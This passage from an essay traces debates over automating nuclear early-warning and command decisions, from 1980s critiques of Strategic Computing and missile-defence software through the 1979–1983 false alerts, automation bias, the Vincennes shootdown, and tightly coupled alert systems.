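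*Blindness in Designing*, a technical report from 1988, describes optimists who thought that researchers might eventually, perhaps in a hundred years, have the understanding and computing power they then lacked. It also gives the opposing argument that much of the background to human judgement is unconscious, so any attempt to represent it in rules is bound to fail. If that is right, more computing power would not have solved this problem for expert systems, though it might help a machine that did not depend on written rules.

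DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, was far more optimistic. At a Senate hearing in April 1984, a panel including Cooper acknowledged that a space-based defence might have to act too quickly for the White House to decide. Senator Joseph Biden asked whether an error might provoke the Soviet Union to launch a real attack, and told the panel to assume that the president made a mistake. Cooper interrupted, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." Biden answered that he did not want Cooper running the program. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman quoted the exchange as evidence that even officials close to the field were unrealistically confident in it.

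Other statements from the Pentagon were more cautious. The journalist Schwartz reported in March 1984 that officials had told Congress to expect people and computers to act as "collaborators" in controlling complex weapons. This seems to promise that people will stay involved, which answers the critics only if those people have enough time and information to overrule the computer.

The computer scientist Mark Stefik defended the research programme in 1985. His *Strategic computing at DARPA* calls it ambitious, perhaps flawed by overscheduling and problems of definition, "but basically sound". Stefik and the critics could both have been right, because a research programme can be sound even if nobody should trust its products with a nuclear decision. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman did not question the importance of artificial intelligence as a technology.

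People in the field also had worries that had little to do with nuclear weapons. In McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985), Drew McDermott described a "deep unease" among experienced researchers that inflated expectations would end in disaster, and he sketched a worst case using the future of Strategic Computing.

### Why testing could not close the gap

Engineers usually discover what they overlooked in a system once it is in use. Smith observed that most programs are accepted because they have worked for a substantial time where they are needed, and that users expect failures along the way. A company that sends out a bill for £0.00 can apologise and change the rule that produced it. Thompson thought it reckless to rely on automatic decisions in situations that, like nuclear warning, did not allow this cycle of use, failure and repair and were too complex for anyone to list every case.

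The Pentagon tested its software extensively. According to Borning, a typical contract required a test for every item in the specification. Such a test can find a place where the program departs from the specification, but there is no test for an item that nobody wrote. The methods available to the designers of a warning system differ in what they compare:

| Method | What it compares | Would it have revealed the moon problem? |
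|---|---|---|
| Proof of correctness | The program with its specification | No |
| Contract tests | The program with each item in its specification | Only if an item covered the moon |
| Simulation | The system with an imagined attack or false alert | Only if somebody imagined the moon |
| Routine operation | The system with the world in peacetime | Yes, and it did |
| Operation in a nuclear crisis | The system with the world in a crisis | Yes, but perhaps too late |

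Simulation was the obvious substitute for testing a system in real use. Thompson argued that a simulation necessarily repeats the specification, including its omissions. This is slightly exaggerated, because a separate team might imagine something the designers had overlooked, but that team cannot show that it has thought of everything either.

Routine operation was better evidence, and Borning acknowledged that it would quickly uncover problems like the false alarm caused by the moon. But nuclear command systems also had to work in times of high tension. As far as the public knew, the American and Soviet systems had never operated with both sides on high alert at once. Creating many such periods to test the systems would have been too dangerous.

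Testing would also have taken a very long time. Suppose engineers want to be 95% sure that an automated system misses no more than 1 false alert in 1,000, the better of the two rates in the earlier example. They need a run of about 3,000 false alerts without a miss, because a system that misses 1 in 1,000 still has about a 5% chance of catching that many in a row (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). NORAD's false alerts led to only four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980. At two a year, 3,000 would take 1,500 years. Routine conferences were much more frequent, but engineers could learn little from them about how the system would perform in a crisis.

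A fault can remain undetected through long use, even in ordinary conditions. The designers of the ARPANET, an early computer network, meant it to survive any single hardware fault, but an unusual one brought it down in October 1980, after several years of operation. Thompson's example was the New York blackout of 1965, in which the computers controlling the power grid worked exactly as specified. Nobody had anticipated the combination of generator problems, and the computers applied inappropriate rules, which caused further unforeseen problems.

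Engineers often protect a system by adding spare components, but this can create new faults. The first space shuttle had four main computers running the same software and a fifth running a different program. While correcting an earlier timing error, programmers introduced a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would not synchronise at start-up. The fault appeared just before the first launch and delayed it. Identical computers also share any gap in their specification, so using four of them would not have stopped a warning system from mistaking the moon for missiles.

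Comparing different kinds of sensor protects better and is the best practical reply to Smith and Thompson. Designers who require evidence of both heat and a moving object, as the American ones did, do not need to foresee every cause of a false alert, as long as the two kinds of sensor give false alerts for different reasons. Borning thought it very unlikely that both would do so at the same time in normal circumstances. But the check has to wait for the radars, and Garwin's launch system would not have used it.

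### Missile defence, the extreme case

Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s* reports that the leaders of Strategic Computing insisted the programme had nothing to do with missile defence. But DARPA's plan called missile defence an "extremely stressing example" of one of the programme's hardest problems. The problem, which particularly concerned commanders, was how autonomous systems would behave during the transition from peace to war, when the rules for using force might change quickly.

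A study team commissioned by the Pentagon estimated that the missile defence would need 6 to 10 million lines of code. This was roughly ten thousand times the length of the longest programs anyone had proved correct, and Borning thought the software would be the most complex ever built. The defence would have about 90 seconds to hit Soviet missiles while their engines were still burning. If something unexpected happened in that time, nobody would be able to diagnose it, let alone change the program, before the time ran out.

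David Parnas, who had resigned from the advisory panel over goals he considered unattainable, examined whether program verification or *automatic programming*, in which a computer writes a program from a specification, could help produce the software. Borning explained that neither technique solves the hardest problem, which is writing the specification that both start from. For missile defence, writing it meant predicting how Soviet missiles and decoys would behave in an attack that the Soviet Union had good reason to make surprising.

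The specification would also keep changing. Engineers would have to update the software whenever the Soviet Union developed a new way to defeat it, and part of the system would be in space, where updates were harder. Borning cited an estimate that 20 to 50% of corrections to a program introduce a new error. At those rates, removing 100 errors takes 125 to 200 corrections, because the new errors have to be corrected too. That is manageable if people can find the new errors by using the program. Engineers could test parts of a missile defence system and run simulations, but the whole system would first operate under real conditions in a nuclear war.

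A second group commissioned by the Pentagon, the Eastport Study Group, agreed that software was the programme's most important problem. It recommended a decentralised design in which battle stations would work largely on their own. The system would then not depend on one enormous program, and a fault in one station would presumably be less likely to disable the rest.

Borning gave two reasons why decentralisation would not remove the difficulty. A station that worked largely on its own would have to do everything the whole system did, from detecting missiles to destroying them, so its software would still be very complex and impossible to test realistically. The stations would also still affect each other. They would need to exchange data to track missiles accurately and to tell warheads from decoys. Even without exchanging data, one station could interfere with another, for example by destroying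 a warhead and so creating noise in the other's sensors. Engineers could not be confident they understood these effects until they had seen them in a realistic battle.

The defence might still have worked, as untested systems sometimes do, and stopping only some of the missiles might have had military value. But President Reagan had promised to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". To fulfil that promise, the United States would have had to trust the defence enough to give up its own missiles. Borning argued that this would be unwise without realistic tests. A country that acted on the assumption that Soviet missiles were useless would face a catastrophe if it was wrong.

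A false alert could also activate the defence and, as Borning feared, set off responses from the rest of the nuclear forces. To reduce this danger, Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, who directed the Strategic Defense Initiative, suggested placing important parts of the system under automatic control only during a crisis. This would make a peacetime accident less likely, but automatic control would begin when an accident was most dangerous and in the conditions engineers had been least able to test.

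### What carries over to learned systems

The critics of the 1980s were mostly discussing programs whose rules people had written. Much of today's artificial intelligence consists of *learned systems*, whose developers choose a large set of examples and a measure of success instead of writing a rule for each case. A training procedure then adjusts the system's internal numbers until it scores well.

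This weakens part of the critics' argument. They thought computers could not acquire common sense because nobody could write it down, but a learned system can pick up patterns nobody has written down. Current language models can give sensible advice about a fallen tree or a flat tyre without a specific rule for either. In 1985 the critics remarked in Computers and People that fully automatic machine translation, which researchers in the 1950s had expected soon, "still eludes us". It is now an everyday service. The claim that computers cannot respond sensibly to anything their designers failed to foresee is no longer true in general.

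Smith's argument holds up better, because it did not depend on written rules or on the limits of the computers he knew. He allowed that somebody might build a genuinely responsible computer in another thousand years, but thought that even this machine would sometimes be wrong, because any reasoning has to simplify the world. In a learned system, much of that simplification comes from the choice of training examples. If developers train a warning system on radar recordings that contain no moonrise, the system may classify a real moonrise correctly or report an attack. The developers cannot predict which from its score on other recordings from the same collection.

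The difficulty is greater for nuclear warning because, as Horowitz pointed out in 2026, developers would have to rely on simulated attacks for training. Thompson's complaint about simulation in the 1980s concerned how engineers tested a system, but simulation also determines what a trained system learns. If developers use the same simulator for training and testing, a high score may show only that the system has learned the simulator's assumptions.

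Proof is also harder to apply to machine learning. A proof of correctness needs a specification, and developers often choose machine learning for a task because they cannot write a precise one. They may be able to prove something narrower, such as that a small change in the input will not change the output, but that would not help with a kind of event missing from the training examples.

Learned systems are also repaired differently from expert systems. After a false alert caused by the moon, an engineer could add a rule about the moon to an expert system and check the rule by reading it. The developers of a learned system would more likely retrain it with added examples of moonrises. Retraining may correct the error, but it can also change how the system responds to other signals, so the developers have to repeat their tests.

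How much this matters depends on the task. Smith borrowed Winograd's idea of a "systematic domain", an area such as warehouse inventories where people can clearly define the relevant objects and relationships in advance. He contrasted these with conflict negotiations and other situations that depend on what people intend. Military forces work in both. A program that forecasts demand for spare parts makes many predictions that events soon confirm or refute, so its developers can find and correct its blind spots, but the developers of a program that recognises nuclear attacks may never have a real one to test it on.

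## What human judgement did, and what is lost without it

The officers who watched for a nuclear attack had never seen a real one either, but they recognised the mistake in time in every serious false alert that has become public. The American alerts of 1979 and 1980 are the best evidence of how they did it, because officials wrote detailed accounts of both.

### The simulated attack of 9 November 1979

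NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live warning display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the usual story, that a technician loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, a distortion. NORAD spent months trying to find out how the simulation reached the display, but its commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that the tests could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

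*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) gave President Carter an official account of what followed. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, wrote most of it.

| Time after the first warning | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | NORAD's display shows a mass attack, and the system automatically sends the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD's staff cannot immediately tell that it is false and begin the alerting procedure. |
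| Under 1 minute | Officers at SAC and the Pentagon, who also receive data directly from the sensors, notice anomalies. |
| About 1 minute | NORAD's staff notice them too. The satellites and radars are working normally and detecting nothing, although the display shows more than 200 submarine missiles on their way. |
| Under 6 minutes | A threat assessment conference concludes that the warning is false. |

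The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives a slightly longer time of eight minutes before NORAD was confident that there was no attack. Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, as had the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board.

Brown told Carter in a memo that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. He admitted that people had made mistakes, but he found the outcome reassuring because the design "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". Brown was responsible for the system, and in the same memo he suggested what officials should tell Congress and the press, so he had reason to stress the good news. But Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote that such alerts were not rare and that the "complacency" about handling them disturbed him.

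Robert Gates, later defence secretary, tells a famous story about this alert in his memoirs. In his version, Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski asked for confirmation before he would call the president. Odom called back to report 2,200 missiles. He called a third time, a minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Historians have since questioned whether these calls took place on 9 November.

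### The faulty chip of June 1980

At 2:26 a.m. in Washington on 3 June 1980, the display at SAC's command post showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still sent the crews of about 100 bombers, according to Borning, to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board.

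Shortly afterwards SAC's display showed land-based missiles on their way, and then the Pentagon's display showed missiles from submarines. According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts were by now convinced that the data was wrong. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. But the routine for such a conference included preparing the Pacific Command's airborne command post for take-off. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

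The computers that analysed the sensor data had worked correctly. The fault was in a machine that put their results into messages for the other command posts. To check that the lines were open, this machine constantly sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. When a 46-cent chip failed, some of the zeros became 2s, so 000 might become 002 or 200. Borning wrote that the chip filled the field with random digits. In the senators' account, his main source, the digit was always 2, and only its position and the command post that received it were random.

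NORAD could not see the error because it had no display of its own outgoing messages. The telephone call mattered because it connected SAC's officers, who could see the false numbers, with NORAD's, who knew they had not detected anything.

NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration, hoping that the error would return, and on the afternoon of 6 June it did. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo from the same day, records that staff kept the incident from escalating to a threat assessment conference and that the president's airborne command post did not move. But some SAC crews started their engines again, three days after an almost identical false alert. SAC's standing instructions did not allow the duty officer to use judgement at that step.

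### Petrov and the satellites

The best-known case is that of Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty at a Soviet warning centre in September 1983 when the system reported that the United States had launched missiles. *'Skynet' Revisited* (Klare, 2020) describes how Petrov waited before informing his superiors and then told them that he believed, correctly, that it was a computer error. *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* (Kania, 2018) explains that he doubted the warning mainly because a real American attack would involve a massive number of missiles and the system had reported only a few. Kania also calls his decision a guess based on gut instinct.

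Petrov kept a false warning from going up the chain of command with an officer's endorsement, but it is not clear whether this prevented a nuclear war, as many accounts say. He had no authority to launch anything. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to believe him, and Soviet radars would have detected no missiles a few minutes later. The Russian government argued in 2006 that nobody would have decided to use nuclear weapons on the evidence of a single system, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. We do not know whether Soviet leaders would have acted on the warning in a very tense year, with minutes to decide.

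### Could a program have made the same judgements?

The officers had different reasons for doubt in each case.

| Reason for doubt | November 1979 | June 1980 | September 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors detected nothing | Yes | Yes | No, the warning came from satellites |
| The pattern did not look like an attack | No, it was a realistic simulation | Yes, the numbers kept changing illogically | Yes, there were too few missiles |
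| Command posts received different warnings | Not reported | Yes | Not reported |

A program could have made some of these checks. Borning noted that the messages of June 1980 had none of the standard protections against transmission errors. If NORAD had used them, the faulty chip would probably not have caused an alert, and no human judgement would have been needed. NORAD added such protections afterwards, along with an alarm that sounded whenever the system sent a message reporting missiles. GAO expected these changes to prevent a recurrence. The June alerts are therefore as much an argument for better engineering as for human judgement.

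Klare's claim that machines are not capable of doubts like Petrov's is too strong, because a programmer can easily write a rule that treats an attack by very few missiles as doubtful. But that rule would not have helped in 1979, when the simulation showed a massive attack, and it would be dangerous if an enemy really did start with a few missiles aimed at the country's leaders. The officers looked for anything that did not fit, rather than relying on a fixed rule, and in each case they found something. A designer can automate any check that somebody has thought of, so the advantage of people is that they can make checks nobody has listed.

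They also knew something about politics. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the scepticism in 1979 to low tension between the United States and the Soviet Union. (Relations had worsened that year, but there was no confrontation that might have led to an attack.) A calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters so much. Suppose that a warning system would certainly detect a real attack and produces two serious false alerts a year, or about 0.0055 a day. Then, for any given day:

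**chance that a warning is real = chance of attack ÷ (chance of attack + chance of false alert)**

If the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in a million, a warning that day is real about 1 time in 5,500. If a severe crisis raises the chance of attack to 1 in 1,000, the warning is real about 15% of the time. Officers should therefore draw very different conclusions from the same display in the two situations. A computer could do this arithmetic, but somebody would have to judge the other government's intentions to tell it how likely an attack was.

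The calculation also shows the limits of what people achieved. In calm periods an officer could safely dismiss almost any warning. In the crisis, an officer who reasoned perfectly would have to take the warning much more seriously, even though it would still be false 85% of the time. The political scientist Scott Sagan, cited by the National Security Archive, argued that the alerts of 1979 and 1980 might have ended worse if there had been serious tension with Moscow or the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time.

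### Computers cannot judge, or ought not to

So far the objection to automated decisions has been the technical one that computers do not judge well enough. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had raised a different objection in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He accepted that artificial intelligence might be possible, but thought people should never let computers make important decisions, because computers would always lack human qualities such as compassion and wisdom. He had become worried after writing ELIZA, a simple conversation program, and watching people attribute human qualities to it.

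The two objections give the same advice about false alerts, but they differ when a warning is true. If an enemy has launched its missiles and the computer has correctly detected them, the technical objection no longer applies. Somebody still has to choose whether to kill millions of people in return, when doing so may no longer protect anyone. On Weizenbaum's view, this choice requires compassion and wisdom. A military planner may regard a person's ability to refuse to retaliate as a defect, because an enemy who expects a refusal has less to fear, but Weizenbaum's argument gives a reason to preserve it.

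The main reply to the moral objection is that acting on it could lead to more deaths. If a computer started fewer wars by mistake than people did, a government that rejected it on principle would be accepting more accidental wars. This reply is persuasive for recognising an attack, because compassion does not help anyone interpret a radar signal. It is much less persuasive for choosing how to respond to a real attack, because there is no agreed measure by which a computer could be more accurate than a person.

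This choice had divided Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, where Smith favoured the technical objection. According to Finn and DuPont, Suchman often led the internal discussions. In the first newsletter, she and John Larson, who directed the Palo Alto chapter together, described something like a division of labour. At local meetings members could discuss the morality of technologies designed for global war, while in public the group would comment specifically on the role of computers in nuclear weapons and strategy.

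The public strategy had clear advantages. Many groups already said that nuclear weapons were immoral, and Finn and DuPont think this one stood out by questioning whether the technology was reliable. Its members gained credibility by criticising a field that paid their salaries. The strategy also let people with different politics join.

A technical objection weakens as the technology improves. It can also imply that a reliable enough computer would be acceptable, which many anti-war members presumably did not believe. Finn and DuPont observe that arguments about unreliable software became much less persuasive once the Cold War ended, even though the weapons remained.

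The group never completely separated its technical objection from its moral one. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman combined the two in their case against Strategic Computing, making a technical claim about unanticipated situations and a moral claim that nobody should take such a risk. Computer science could not establish how small a chance of accidental nuclear war is acceptable.

### How judgement can disappear while a person remains

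A government can promise to keep a person "in the loop", who must approve a decision before it takes effect, and still lose most of what the officers of 1979 and 1980 contributed.

One way to lose human judgement while keeping an officer in the loop is to shorten the time for a decision. The conference in November 1979 took almost six minutes to reach its conclusion. Klare points out that some of the new missiles that major powers are developing could reach their targets in as little as five minutes. An officer would have to approve or reject a warning before such a conference could finish, without the opportunity to ask anyone else what their screens showed.

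Human judgement can also be lost when a program merges the data before anyone sees it. Borning worried that this "data fusion" would leave people less time to check the result. The alerts of 1979 and 1980 suggest that merging everything into a single consistent picture might also hide the contradictions that expose a false alarm. Officers recognised both alerts as false by comparing NORAD's processed warning with the sensors' own data, and in June 1980 the difference between SAC's screen and the Pentagon's also helped.

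Designers could make a fusion program highlight disagreements instead of resolving them, and Kania recommends building in several independent ways to check a system's output against reality. But fusion is meant to relieve commanders of too much information. Klare reported in 2020 that the Pentagon was developing a command system that would first reduce data from many sensors to concise summaries and later suggest responses. General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that this system and the nuclear command system were "intertwined", though some nuclear elements would stay separate.

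*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement, can defeat the human check even when people have enough time and all the data. Kania's example is the Patriot, a highly automated American air defence system involved in two cases of friendly fire in 2003. She blames naive trust in the system and poor preparation of its operators. Petrov's colleagues might have trusted their system in the same way. Klare fears that a president under pressure would simply accept a computer's advice to retaliate, and he cites a prediction in a 2018 RAND study that commanders would treat such advice as at least equal to that of human advisers.

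*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) argues that letting machines predict while people judge will not avoid these problems, as some hope, because the boundary between the two tasks will not hold. The OODA loop is the American strategist John Boyd's description of decisions as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Boyd thought that orientation, the experience and cultural background through which people interpret what they observe, shaped every other step. If a machine selects and interprets the information, it has done part of the orienting before the commander starts to decide. The article's case is mostly theoretical, but it fits the events of June 1980 well. SAC's duty officer decided to protect his bombers, which was sensible given the information on his screen, but that information was wrong.

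### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a system that combined radar, computers and weapons control. Its crew was fighting Iranian gunboats and believed the airliner was a fighter about to attack. The airliner had been in the air for only about seven minutes when it was destroyed.

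Kania presents the case as one of too much trust in a computer. In her account, Aegis wrongly identified the airliner as a fighter, and the crew did not challenge it, partly because its interface was so complex. But the Navy's own inquiry found from the ship's recorded data that Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off. Members of the crew had reported that it was descending towards the ship. The inquiry suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had led them to distort what they saw.

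The crew's belief about the altitude contradicted the computer, so on this point they did not suffer from automation bias. Accepting the computer's output would have given them a reason to hold fire. This supports the view that a machine might sometimes make better decisions than a frightened crew, and it undermines the idea that a person in the loop is enough to prevent a disaster.

The case gives less support to full automation. Correct altitude data does not settle whether an aircraft is hostile, since a fighter can climb too. A program would have needed some other rule to decide when to fire. The displays may also have contributed, because the crew had to work out from successive numbers whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Better displays might have helped more than taking away the crew's authority would have.

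The *Vincennes* strongly supports another of the critics' claims, that people judge badly when they have to act fast. The ship's captain thought he might lose his ship if he waited. The officers at NORAD and SAC had a little time, and the most drastic step they had to take at first was to start some engines. The difference in outcome may be due more to these conditions than to the quality of the people or their computers.

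### People fail too

Defenders of automation can point to many failures in which computers played little part. In September 1983, a few weeks before Petrov's decision, the Soviet Union shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a civilian aircraft that had strayed into its airspace. Borning noted that Soviet forces shot it down more than two hours after it had entered, so a lack of time does not fully explain the mistake. In 2006 the American air force mistakenly sent nose-cone assemblies for nuclear missiles to Taiwan, and in 2007 it accidentally moved nuclear cruise missiles from one base to another.

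People can also be too sceptical. After the alert of 3 June, Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" while staff searched for the source of the bad data. They asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack that began with similar errors. Checklists would help, because people under extreme pressure need instructions prepared in advance. But checklists could not cover every situation, and the senators doubted whether the controllers' training taught them the right balance between following a list and using their judgement.

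The record of human success is also too short to prove much. People caught all five serious false alerts in this account (1960, 1979, two in June 1980, and 1983), but officers who missed 45 in every 100 would still catch five in a row about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Staff also correctly dismissed hundreds of minor warnings, which is further evidence in their favour, though mostly about routine conditions. The critics were right that nobody could test an automated system in a nuclear crisis, but nobody could test the people in one either.

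People and computers check each other best when they make different mistakes. On the *Vincennes* the computer had the correct altitude, and in June 1980 the people had the correct interpretation. In both cases the two together could do better than either alone, if people could easily see what the computer had measured and had time to think about it.

### Recent evidence and promises

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in an experiment published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make an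 officer's judgement worse, while thorough training might improve it. But the participants were members of the public under no threat of attack, so the experiment cannot show how officers would behave in a real crisis.

In a commentary that Klare discusses, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin suggested that the United States might need a system that could detect an attack, decide on a response and direct its forces by itself. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's centre for artificial intelligence, rejected the proposal in 2019. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. American policy that year also required a person in the loop for every action critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out.

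In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first joint statement by the United States and China on the subject, but it created no legal obligation and no way to verify compliance. The following month Congress passed a defence act making it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human actions. In late 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Most of the nuclear-armed countries did not support it, and such resolutions are not binding.

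These commitments would rule out a computer that launched missiles by itself, the case that worried Weizenbaum most, but they offer less protection against the gradual loss of judgement. Kania noted in 2018 that the American military had no full, formal definition of "in the loop". The later promises set no minimum time for a person to decide, and they do not require that officers be able to see the sensors' data separately from a program's interpretation of it.

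## How two alert systems could drive each other towards war

The officers who dismissed the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 relied heavily on their satellites and radars detecting nothing. If the Soviet Union had noticed American bomber crews starting their engines and raised its own readiness, American sensors could have detected real military activity, and the officers might not have had this reassurance.

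The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a disarmament group, describes how a false alert could lead to war in this way:

1. One side's warning system produces a false alert.
2. That side raises the readiness of its nuclear forces while officers check the alert.
3. The other side detects the change and raises its own readiness.
4. The first side detects this response, which seems to confirm the original alert, and prepares further.

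The error in the last step is treating the response as independent evidence. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a warning on a calm day had about a 1 in 5,500 chance of being real. Suppose officers then see Soviet bombers preparing to fly and think this is 1,000 times as likely before an attack as on an ordinary day. If they combine this with the first warning, the chance of an attack seems to rise to about 15%. But if the Soviet Union would have prepared its bombers anyway in response to the American alert, the chance is still about 1 in 5,500. The officers can correct for this only if they know what the other side has seen.

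### One system with two halves

The idea that American and Soviet forces had become a single system comes mainly from Paul Bracken's 1983 book *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces*. Bracken worried that preparations to control a nuclear war might make one more likely in a crisis. According to The New York Review of Books, most discussion of nuclear weapons assumed instead that the danger depended on the prudence of national leaders.

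Bracken's later essay *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces* calls the shift to *tight coupling* the greatest change in nuclear forces in 25 years. Tight coupling is a link between systems so quick and direct that a fault in one spreads before anyone can stop it. Conventional armies had survived by being loosely coupled, since a commander could sacrifice one part to save the rest. Loose coupling was too dangerous for a nuclear force, because a single enemy submarine might destroy many of its bombers or kill the country's leaders. Commanders therefore responded to every small threat, using central direction, immediate warning and prearranged reactions, so a faulty chip in Colorado could cause an aircraft to take off in Hawaii.

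The coupling may have been looser than Bracken thought. He wrote that American missile and submarine bases automatically went on higher alert in November 1979, but Harold Brown told President Carter that no nuclear forces had done so.

The two countries' forces were also coupled to each other, because each side's satellites and listening posts monitored the other's forces and even its warning systems. Bracken gives an example from April 1978, when two Soviet submarines came unusually close to the American east coast. The United States raised the alert level at several bomber bases and moved aircraft to other airfields, partly to show that it had noticed. The Soviet Union apparently detected this almost at once, and the submarines soon returned to their usual positions. The episode shows that the forces could react to each other quickly, although in this case the danger had fallen by the end.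 Coupling makes a crisis worse when each side answers a threatening move with one of its own instead of backing off.

Bracken worried about several faults or unexpected events happening close together, because there were too many combinations for designers to prepare for all of them. He did not expect a single fault to start a war, and thought this had become less likely since the early 1960s because more complex warning systems had more checks.

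The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a more general explanation in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He called an accident "normal" if the structure of a system makes it bound to happen eventually, even when designers and operators do their jobs well. Such accidents occur in systems whose parts are tightly coupled and can also interact in ways that nobody can foresee. In Perrow's theory, a safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest. In June 1980, for example, the faulty chip turned NORAD's own test messages into reports of an attack. But the theory cannot be used to predict how often accidents will happen, so "eventually" could mean ten years or a thousand.

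### Why a crisis tightens the coupling

Borning thought that in calm periods the combined system had enough human checks to withstand one error, or perhaps a few. Going on alert removes some of these checks so that forces can act more quickly. It also gives the other side more activity to detect and creates more opportunities for mistakes.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, describes how the standard of evidence for an attack could fall in a crisis between the United States and Russia. Officers would need a report from only one kind of sensor to declare high confidence in an attack. They would also treat the loss of a sensor to presumed hostile action as a sign of attack. If a satellite broke down during the crisis, they could therefore lose a way to check a warning and mistake the breakdown for confirmation of it.

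Bracken imagined alerts rising until one side dispersed its nuclear weapons, attacked submarines near its coast or interfered with satellites. Even if neither government wanted war, each could come to believe that it had to choose between striking first and striking second.

The physicist Ashton Carter, who later became defence secretary, was not one of the objectors but shared some of this concern. He considered the June 1980 alert unimportant in itself because the false data changed erratically and the world was calm. But Carter (1985), in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War*, added that a less obvious fault at a tenser time could be more troublesome.

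In the example with invented numbers, each alert had a 9 in 10 chance of provoking another, so one false alert led to an average of ten alerts in total. If a crisis raised the average number of alerts that each one provoked to one or more, the expected total would have no limit. Something outside the loop, such as a telephone call between the two governments, would have to stop the exchange.

### Four reports on one night

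The critics' best example of errors reinforcing each other was from 5 November 1956. Britain and France were attacking Egypt over the Suez Canal, and the Soviet Union had strongly warned both countries. Hungarians were also rising up against Soviet control. Late that afternoon, the White House received a Soviet suggestion that American and Soviet forces act together at Suez, and four reports arrived the same night.

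| Report | What was really happening |
|---|---|
| Unidentified jets were over Turkey, and the Turkish air force had gone on alert | Radar had picked up a flock of swans |
| A hundred Soviet MiG-15 fighters were over Syria | A much smaller escort was bringing Syria's president home from Moscow |
| Somebody had shot down a British Canberra bomber over Syria | The bomber had mechanical trouble |
| A Soviet fleet was moving through the Dardanelles | The fleet was on a long-scheduled exercise |

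The reports made each other more believable. Only Soviet MiGs could shoot down a high-flying Canberra, so the loss of the bomber fitted the report of fighters over Syria. Analysts also expected the Soviet Union to move its fleet out of the Black Sea before a war. General Andrew Goodpaster, a White House aide, reportedly feared that the events might set off NATO's operations plan, which then meant all-out nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

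More accurate sensors would have solved only part of the problem, because the fleet really was in the Dardanelles and there were Soviet aircraft over Syria. The mistake was to think these events were connected. Bracken expected this mistake to become more likely as warning networks grew, because they would detect more events that happened to coincide. Ten unusual events in one night make 45 pairs that might seem related, and a hundred make 4,950.

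The case is weaker evidence for the full loop, because Bracken describes no Soviet reaction to a Western alert that night. Computers also played no important part in the events. Bracken acknowledged that the White House's reaction was not fully known, so it is unclear how close anyone came to carrying out the plan.

### How well 1914 fits

Bracken and Borning both cited the start of the First World War as a precedent. In Bracken's account, the European powers had spent the previous decade making interlocking mobilisation plans. After the assassination in Sarajevo, each mobilisation moved Europe closer to war, with no way to turn back. Political leaders lost control even though nothing had malfunctioned.

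The comparison with 1914 fits because military staffs had prepared the plans years earlier, governments could see each other mobilise, and generals thought it dangerous to be late. The nuclear powers had far less time. The 1914 crisis lasted weeks, so governments could exchange many messages, whereas a missile could cross from one superpower to the other in half an hour.

Nuclear alerts are easier to reverse than the mobilisations of 1914. Germany's plan required its army to begin invading its neighbours almost as soon as it mobilised, while a bomber crew can turn its engines off again. American forces went on a very high alert during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and later stood down. Leaders in 1914 could also hope to win. Some historians, most famously Fritz Fischer, have argued that Germany's leaders were willing to start a major war, in which case the mobilisations did not simply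 carry them along. The crisis of 1914 is therefore a reasonable precedent for military preparations that reinforce each other, but not for a war caused by a false alert.

### What the Soviet Union did in 1980 and 1983

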